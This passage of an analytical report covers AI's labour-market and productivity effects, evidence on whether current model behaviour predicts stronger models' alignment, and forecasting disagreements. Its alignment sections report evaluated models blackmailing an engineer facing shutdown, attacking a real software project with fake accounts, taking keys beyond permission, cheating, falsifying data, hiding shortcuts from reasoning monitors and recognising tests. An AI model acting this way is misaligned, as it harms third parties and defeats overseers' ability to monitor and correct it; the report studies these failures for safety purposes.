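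Edlich and Slok found the largest declines among service workers and the lowest paid, and no significant effect on top earners. This is odd, because programmers and other professionals were among the earliest heavy users of AI. Wages for the lowest paid had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and part of the decline could be that surge fading. The study would be stronger if it showed that low-paid occupations with little AI use had kept their gains.

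By November 2026, there was more direct evidence of weak white-collar employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs, which is why it hasn't caused a jump in unemployment.

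The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause, at least at first. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and professional services from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Agents capable of much office work came about three years later. The institute also blames firms' efforts to streamline and to correct excessive pandemic hiring. Output in these industries kept growing while employment fell, which would happen whether firms were automating work or cutting staff they had never needed.

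Overhiring doesn't easily explain the whole gap, however. Firms that had hired too many people would be expected to return to the old trend, not fall 1.5 million jobs below it. The trend may also have changed. Levanon, who works on the labour market for Burning Glass, notes that the working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy has had a major effect, so some of the missing jobs might not have existed even without AI. But a shortage of workers doesn't explain why office employment shrank while other employment grew. Levanon reports a shortage of blue-collar workers and high unemployment among young graduates, which suggests that demand for office workers has weakened.

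AI probably explains little of the decline before 2025 and some of the decline since, though nobody has a reliable figure for the later share. A good test would compare office jobs in which agents now do well with office jobs in which they still do badly, before and after December 2025. Both groups went through the same pandemic hiring and population change, so a gap that opened only after agents became useful would be hard to attribute to anything else. New kinds of work might be harder to find in the data because, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out, standard labour statistics can miss jobs created by new technologies.

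### Slow diffusion or the bottom of a J

Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is consistent with two explanations. AI may be spreading slowly, so there isn't much effect to measure yet. Or the economy may be in the early part of a J-curve, with AI already adding a percentage point to growth while firms' work on reorganising, which isn't counted as output, lowers measured growth by the same amount.

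National figures separate the two only when the later rise is large or long. Suppose annual productivity growth usually strays about 1.5 points from its average, and analysts want an increase to be twice its standard error before they believe it. An increase of d points then takes (3 / d)² years to confirm:

| Extra growth a year | Years needed to confirm it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
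| 2 points | 2 to 3 |
| 3 points | 1 |

It would not take long to recognise an economy growing at 10%. More moderate growth, which includes most of what economists expect, would be harder to recognise.

Suppose firms began seriously reorganising around agents at the start of 2026 and need about four years to finish. Under a J-curve, measured growth would stay near 2.2% or lower until about 2030, then rise to perhaps 3 or 4% for several years. Analysts could confirm a two-point rise by about 2033, but a one-point rise only near the end of the 2030s. Under slow diffusion, growth would instead stay within about half a point of its long-run average into the late 2030s, while AI's share of working time rose slowly.

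Comparisons between firms could give an answer sooner. On a J-curve, early adopters fall behind similar firms for a year or two and then overtake them. Under slow diffusion, adopters make small gains from the start, and the national figure stays flat because few firms use AI heavily. About five years of records should be enough to tell these patterns apart, provided statistical agencies ask firms how much staff time goes into reorganising as well as how much they use AI. The question about staff time is needed because a firm halfway through a useful reorganisation can report the same output per hour as one that has wasted its money on AI.

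## Does the behaviour of present models show how stronger ones will behave?

Productivity figures may eventually show how much AI has changed the economy, but not whether AI systems do what people want, which researchers call alignment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting its limits. AISI considers alignment much harder to test than ability, because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance.

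Developers can test only existing models. The behaviour of much stronger models matters more, and forecasting it requires an assumption about how behaviour changes between generations.

### Small steps and early faults

The argument for expecting stronger models to behave like present ones is that each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, and developers train it on much the same data with much the same methods. A fault that would be dangerous in a strong model should therefore appear first in a weaker one, where it does less damage. Developers can then look for the cause, change the training and check the next model.

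In one example, Anthropic's researchers placed models in a fictional company that was about to shut them down, and let them find evidence of an engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. The technical account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the fault mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test had the model act alone with tools.

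The diagnosis also supports the opposing view. Training that was good enough for chatbots did not carry over when models became agents, and Anthropic fixed the problem only after a test revealed it.

### What could be different about a stronger model

A stronger model may behave well in tests because it recognises them. It may also face choices that no earlier model had, as agents did when they first got tools. Correcting faults as they appear works only if the developer can still make corrections after a failure, and a single failure might prevent that if the model copied itself elsewhere or disabled its monitoring.

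Kutasov and colleagues say models aren't yet capable enough for a fault like blackmail to be catastrophic. That is reassuring, but it also means nobody has seen how a model behaves when a catastrophic action would succeed. Testers can plant a weakness that appears to offer such an opportunity and watch whether the model exploits it, but they learn little if the model can tell that the weakness was planted.

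Correction also takes time. UK AISI detected a serious incident on 28 July 2026 and published its alignment investigation on 23 October. At the latest rate METR measured, time horizons grow by about 70% over a period that long. If AI research speeds up, investigators will fall further behind the models in use.

The two views predict different changes from one generation of models to the next. If good conduct carries over, newer models should behave better on tests written after their training, on tests they don't recognise as tests, and in ordinary use, and their remaining faults should be of kinds already seen in earlier models. If it doesn't, models should improve most on tests that resemble their training, newer models should recognise tests more often, and serious faults should keep appearing where nobody was testing for them.

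### Training that reaches new situations

To reduce blackmail and similar misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%.

They then tried data much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. This worked as well as 28 times as much data of the first kind, and the model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, and when they skipped that step, misconduct stayed at 19%.

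Training on near-copies of a test can make the test useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

Good behaviour in training does not establish how a model will behave elsewhere. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could show different values in new situations if they had first been trained on different documents about the values their developer intended.

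Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was gloomier in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found their best method after trying several that carried over badly, and they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models. They have no systematic evidence on whether the method will keep working as models grow. Good conduct seems able to carry over to quite different situations, but developers can't assume it will.

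### An attack on a real software project

The July incident began as a hacking exercise in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

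To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Agents on long tasks keep a running summary of their work. The investigators stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack, added evidence to its summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

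After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But when it went back to the task, it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Asking a model questions is evidently a poor way to predict what it will do in the middle of a hard task. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would cause harm. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three of them.

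The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, is newer and made no attacks. Newer Claude models mention more often that they may be in a test of their alignment, and those that do generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of it came from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This experiment can't settle the disagreement because Opus 5.5 made no attacks to study.

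### Mistaking the real world for a test

When Toner asked in 2025 whether AI would remain a tool, models had only begun to remark that a situation looked like a test. The usual worry was that they would behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Mythos 5 instead mistook real people for part of a test. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would also have one.

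Four earlier incidents followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises run by a partner company. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were online, and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

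Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models. This only half fits the case for carry-over, because the faults appeared early but Anthropic did not correct them in time.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence even when a model has stated that its surroundings are simulated, though some testers would rather discount it because an attack on imaginary people hurts nobody. A model that attacks only people it believes are imaginary is safe only if it is almost always right about who is real, and these models were wrong too often to meet that standard.

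### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows an unusually detailed comparison between a model and its predecessor:

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted targets during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
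| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in a research task run by Apollo Research, an outside tester | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misconduct in simulated everyday coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the tests on warnings and on the automatic reviewer after Astra had finished training. Carry-over predicts improvement on tests like these.

The last row comes closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents and had each model redo the final step, with another AI simulating the tools. Serious misconduct fell by about half, a much smaller drop than in the tests designed to provoke it. That is an improvement, but if companies give agents more than twice as many tasks, the total number of serious incidents will rise. Some faults became more common. Astra searched for passwords and access keys more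 often than Sol did. In one case, when asked to look into duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

Test recognition doesn't easily explain the improvement in the coding simulation. Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written this, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer serious flags to 57%. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A model asked to tell Astra's simulated runs from the original ones was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Astra could have recognised some tests without writing it down.

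Test recognition is a bigger problem for Apollo's result. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in half of Apollo's runs. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that low rates of misconduct under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A UK AISI result points the other way. It put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, it attacked in 2 of 500 runs. Astra therefore seems much better than its predecessors at obeying stated limits but, in this setting, no better at inferring unstated ones. Astra may also have attacked because it correctly judged the targets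 to be fake, a possibility UK AISI was still investigating.

Differences between developers are just as large. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The leading companies' newest models did best, so greater ability doesn't seem to bring more cheating at present levels, although more capable models may also be better at recognising the scenarios as tests.

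A spread this wide, including between two models from the same company, suggests that conduct depends heavily on how a developer trains each model. Conduct can also change fast, given how much cheating METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol as recently as June. This makes it harder to forecast whether conduct will get better or worse, since a company that can improve a model's conduct so much in a few months could presumably also make it worse by accident.

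### How training can spoil the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from reading what models write while they reason, and a mistake in training can make it unreliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

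Anyone who monitored the run by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but the model had partly learned to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Google found the problem because it had another way to detect shortcuts. There may be no other way to detect a subtler fault, such as deliberately poor work on safety research.

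Written reasoning can also become less informative without a mistake like Google's. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' did, and that Astra can do much more than they could without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by grading the reasoning directly. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has little evidence that Astra does this unprompted, but each generation's record of good conduct will be weaker evidence if its reasoning becomes harder to read.

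Mythos 5 showed a further problem, because its reasoning was legible but wrong. It concluded that its targets were simulated and wrote justifications for attacking them. It also carried out one of the four earlier break-ins. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged its behaviour there, because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

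### What a run of good behaviour can show

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np equals −ln(0.05), or about 3. So if testers see no failures in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million tasks |
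|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The third row uses OpenAI's coding simulation. Neither model did anything there in the worst category, misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. This is good evidence that such behaviour isn't common in this kind of work, but it can't rule out dozens of cases a day if agents do a million such tasks a day.

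Testing finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. In 10,000 trials, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 is almost certain to appear, while one that occurs once in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing. Since developers correct the faults they find, those that remain in a well-tested model will mostly be rare, or confined to situations nobody has tested.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations that matter. Apollo ran one version of its research task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified data. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times. Repeating one scenario thousands of times measures behaviour in that scenario precisely but gives very little information about others. If a fault depends mainly on the situation, n should be the number of different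 situations tested. A model that showed no fault in 25 scenarios could still show it in up to about 12% of situations of the same general kind, however often testers repeated each scenario.

The result is weaker still if the model recognises some of the trials as tests. If it recognises a share w of them and always behaves well in those, only the rest count as evidence, and the limit becomes 3 / ((1 − w)n). Recognising half the trials doubles the limit, and recognising 99% of them raises it a hundredfold. If the model recognises all of them, the trials set no limit on how it behaves elsewhere.

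Records of actual use avoid part of this problem and can be very large. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins. It then searched about 481 million, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other incident of similar severity. But dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach outside systems.

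If a model behaves well over a long run of varied work and shows few signs of knowing it is being tested, that is good evidence that it won't often misbehave in similar work. It is weaker evidence about the model's successor, which may have a different failure rate, and weaker still if the successor will do new kinds of work. If a failure would leave no chance of correction, even a rate of one in a million could be too high, and nobody can run millions of realistic trials to check for it. UK AISI responded to the July incident by rebuilding its testing environments so that they prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

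## What evidence would bring people who disagree closer together?

UK AISI's rebuilt test environments are worth having whether or not models prove trustworthy, but few decisions about AI are that easy. How many chips to buy, what to study and whether to restrict training all depend on how fast AI will advance, and people who have read the same evidence disagree about that by decades. New evidence will bring them closer only if it is much more likely under one view than under the other.

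### How far an observation should move people

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. To update a belief, a person converts the probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will take over AI research by 2030, and another gives 80%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 4 to 1. If they agree on the likelihood ratio, they should move like this:

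| Likelihood ratio | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| 3 | 25% | 92% | 67 points |
| 10 | 53% | 98% | 45 points |
| 100 | 92% | 99.8% | 8 points |
| 1/10 | 1% | 29% | 27 points |

A ratio of 10 is strong evidence. An observation would have that ratio if it had a 50% chance on one view and 5% on the other, yet it would still leave these two people 45 points apart. The second person's odds are 36 times the first's in every row, so the original disagreement never goes away, but with enough evidence it stops mattering. Evidence can also push people apart for a while. For example, a ratio of 10 moves one person from 1% to 9% and another from 20% to 71%.

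The first row describes a lot of AI news. If both people were 95% sure that next year's models would beat this year's on tests, the ratio is 1, and better scores shouldn't change either person's mind.

Even a spectacular result can favour one view over another by only a modest ratio. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann proof counts as such a result, but it favours the first group's view over the second's by a ratio of only 81 to 30, or 2.7. The proof came 14 years before the deadline, which is more informative, but calculating how much more would require the experts' probabilities for earlier dates.

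Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest is each expert's own uncertainty, so a panel that agreed completely would still be unsure.

### RAND's three cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall forecast. Sarma and colleagues identify three, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff, and suggest what would resolve each. Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text.

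The main disagreement about capabilities is whether existing designs will reach AGI with more compute and data, or whether researchers need something fundamentally new. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds the second view because he thinks LLMs lack a model of the world and can't plan. In a stronger version of this view, current systems also couldn't invent the designs that would replace them, so progress would have to wait for people to do it.

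RAND suggests a test: watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train perform. Both sides expect these models to score better on benchmarks, so higher scores alone would barely favor either view. Their ability to handle unfamiliar reasoning, cause and effect, and long problems with many steps would be more informative. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so the test probably isn't many years away.

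The results of 2026 already count against the strongest claims that LLMs are insufficient. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been very surprising if LLMs could only repeat patterns. A sceptic can answer that success in those environments, as in mathematics, is easy to check. Until there is an agreed way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples, each side can also interpret new results in its own favour. Carlini has asked sceptics to commit in advance to what would count against their view, which would help if they updated their lists before each large model appeared.

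The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually resolve this disagreement. They cite a field experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. Both sides can use that result. Current productivity figures don't settle the question either, because they are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people may have to see how systems far more capable than today's deal with real obstacles, or work out in theory how capable a system must be to overcome them.

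Some people's economic forecasts hardly depend on AI capability. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) describes a survey that asked economists to assume very rapid progress, with AI outperforming top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030 and handling nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, down from 61%, which would be the lowest share since records began in the 1940s but far from mass idleness. No test score could bring these economists much closer to someone who expects explosive growth. Schubert suspects that they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. If so, living through it might change their minds.

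The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Some expect a gradual climb with plenty of warning, some expect AI research to compress years of progress into months, and others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. People sometimes mean different things by "slow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if that took decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called it slow if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, just short of what Nordhaus would call a singularity.

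The most direct evidence would be the share of frontier AI research that AI carries out. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if that share passes 50%. But companies might need more automation just to keep up their present pace. Measures of progress itself, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as before, are better evidence if outsiders can check them. AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing it, while RAND more modestly proposes that companies share it with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

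Better data on the present would help as much as better data on the trend. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made coding about twice as fast. The evidence for it ranged from a METR study, whose lowest figure was 1.04 times, to a survey of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged 4 times. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In Lifland and colleagues' simplest model, the speedup minus one grows exponentially, so the two extremes become 0.04 and 3, which are 75-fold apart, or more than six doublings. Two people could therefore agree on the doubling time and the threshold to be reached, and still differ about the date by more than six doubling times.

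### Steve Newman's indicators after two years

In January 2025 the writer Steve Newman tried to make such disagreements testable. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the slowest and fastest paths he could defend and lists signs the public could use to tell them apart. By AGI he meant AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

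On the slow path, reasoning models keep improving at well-defined problems with clear answers but at little else. Agents remain disappointing until well past 2030, AI makes researchers only about twice as productive, and by 2035 it is at least as important as the smartphone but hasn't radically changed how the world works. On the fast path, AI generates its own training data and does a growing share of AI research, and agents become useful in 2026. Even on this path, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

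If the fast path was right, he expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". As of December 2026, they can be graded as follows:

| Sign of the fast path | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving in mathematics and code | Met | 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 |
| The same methods work where answers aren't clear-cut | Not met | METR found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful |
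| More ability at work that doesn't fit in a chat window | Met, but the bar was low | Agents finish about a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour jobs unaided |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Too vague | Large gains at OpenAI, but no stated threshold |
| Widely used agents that can plan for several hours | Met in software | METR time horizons of up to 27 hours |
| People hand over longer tasks and find it worth the cost | Met | OpenAI's researchers delegate longer work and use far more agent time |
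| AI spreads beyond early adopters and fits in like a new hire | Not met | AI still can't learn a job over months |
| A larger model that is better at many things at once | Too vague | Companies rarely disclose the size of their models |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Met | Up 84% in a year at four large companies |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Not met in public | No known method for continuous learning |

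Five signs were met, three were not, and two were too vague to grade. A stricter grader would also mark the sign about agents as unmet, because Newman asked for adoption across "a wide range of consumer and workplace applications". Adoption among programmers is hard to dispute. Cotra (2026) reports in *Science and speculation* that when METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI.

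Whether a breakthrough is missing is also less clear than it seems. One that Newman hoped for was "knowledge in the world", which included letting AI write and revise its own notes and to-do lists. Agents already do part of this when they keep running summaries on long tasks. Another was robust operation over several hours, which agents have achieved in software without any single invention that outsiders can identify. He may have misjudged what progress required rather than how much of it there would be.

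So 2026 fell short of Newman's standard for the fast path. It doesn't fit the slow path any better, because on that path, problems that take people more than a few hours were supposed to be especially hard for AI.

Some signs are also stronger evidence than others. FrontierMath produced the most dramatic result, but Newman expected impressive scores on it on the slow path too, so its ratio is not far above 1. Agents that work for hours are much better evidence, because we would expect them on the fast path but not on the slow one. Suppose the agents multiply the odds of the fast path by eight, and the three signs that failed divide them by four. Those numbers are guesses, but together they would double the odds. The person at 10% would move to 18% and the person at 80% to 89%, so after two years the gap between them would have grown slightly, from 70 points to 71.

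Some people who expect fast progress don't think the disagreement depends on the missing abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that outsiders would be able to see the answer. Given how much METR had to redact, he was about half right to doubt it. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, already slightly above the twofold gain that the slow path allowed.

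### Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

In November 2026, Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*) had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

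Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", in which AI makes research so much more efficient that the feedback loop continues for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research, with 2027 slightly more likely than not, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" after that.

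Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree much less than the people at 10% and 80%, whose odds differ by a factor of 36. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, his odds are about five times Erdil's. Both men said that the difference wasn't huge and that civilisation needs a sensible plan on either estimate. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed. People with different probabilities can still agree on what to do if both probabilities are high enough to justify the same action.

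Erdil made two predictions for 2027 that anyone can check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions are a good test of Erdil's view, but they won't do much to settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who presumably expects at least as much progress by then. If both predictions come true, that will barely favor either view over the other. If both fail, that will count against both views, and more heavily against Kokotajlo's.

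Kokotajlo's forecast for AI research is a better test. Suppose companies have a four-in-five chance of fully automating AI research in 2027 if an explosion is coming before 2029, and a one-in-five chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 4 in either direction:

| By the end of 2027 | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 55% |
| Companies have fully automated AI research | 50% | 83% |
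| They have not | 6% | 23% |

Erdil might not accept that ratio. He questions how strong the feedback loop is, so he could watch a company automate its research and still expect progress to stall for lack of compute. What happened over the following months would be stronger evidence for him. People who disagree about how the world works often also disagree about what an observation means, so they should agree on the ratio before they make the observation.

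Erdil has already shortened his timeline considerably. The opening chapter of an earlier interview with Patel was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", but his median for full automation is now 2040. The two terms may not mean the same thing, but full automation is usually the harder target, which would make the shift even larger. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, superintelligence will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. RAND cites Christiano as the main proponent of gradual takeoff, but his version of gradual was always fast by ordinary standards, so this forecast needn't contradict his older view.

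The two men also disagreed about a central question that test scores can't settle, which is how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. The answer depends on how much the behavior of current AIs reveals about stronger models.

### Asking opponents to find their own cruxes

The most careful attempt to find evidence that would persuade both sides took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups looked for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential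 catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worried participants said they changed their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, rather than because of anything the sceptics told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding.

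The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer is expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. This is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely people think each one is, so an answer that surprised one side could shrink the gap considerably more. The researchers also point out that if people could expect one question to remove most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

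The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. At least half the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be 5 to 10% as informative as being told the final outcome. In the study's illustration, a sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance took place, and a worried person at 25% would fall to 6.2% if a different event did, changing their odds by factors of about 3.5 and 5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which most public arguments are about, would do little to change either group's forecasts.

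Since then, there have been events close to the demonstrations the sceptics asked for. In one, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though it mistook the project for part of a simulation and wasn't trying to copy itself or avoid shutdown. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people what they think now.

The study was about catastrophe, so its results may not carry over to disagreements about dates. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant thinking work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

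Small shifts in belief are normal in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers, often saying that they now understood better when each theory held.

### Disagreements that data may not settle

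Honest disagreement can last when people start with different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann about people who start with the same ones. If two perfectly rational people have identical starting beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate and rationality, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their estimates must be the same. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who reasons from the usual pace of history and someone who reasons from extinct mammals, because their starting beliefs differ.

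Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the dispute over AI is of this kind. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it for many different reasons. Every position, they say, depends on answers to three questions that science can't prove:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it?
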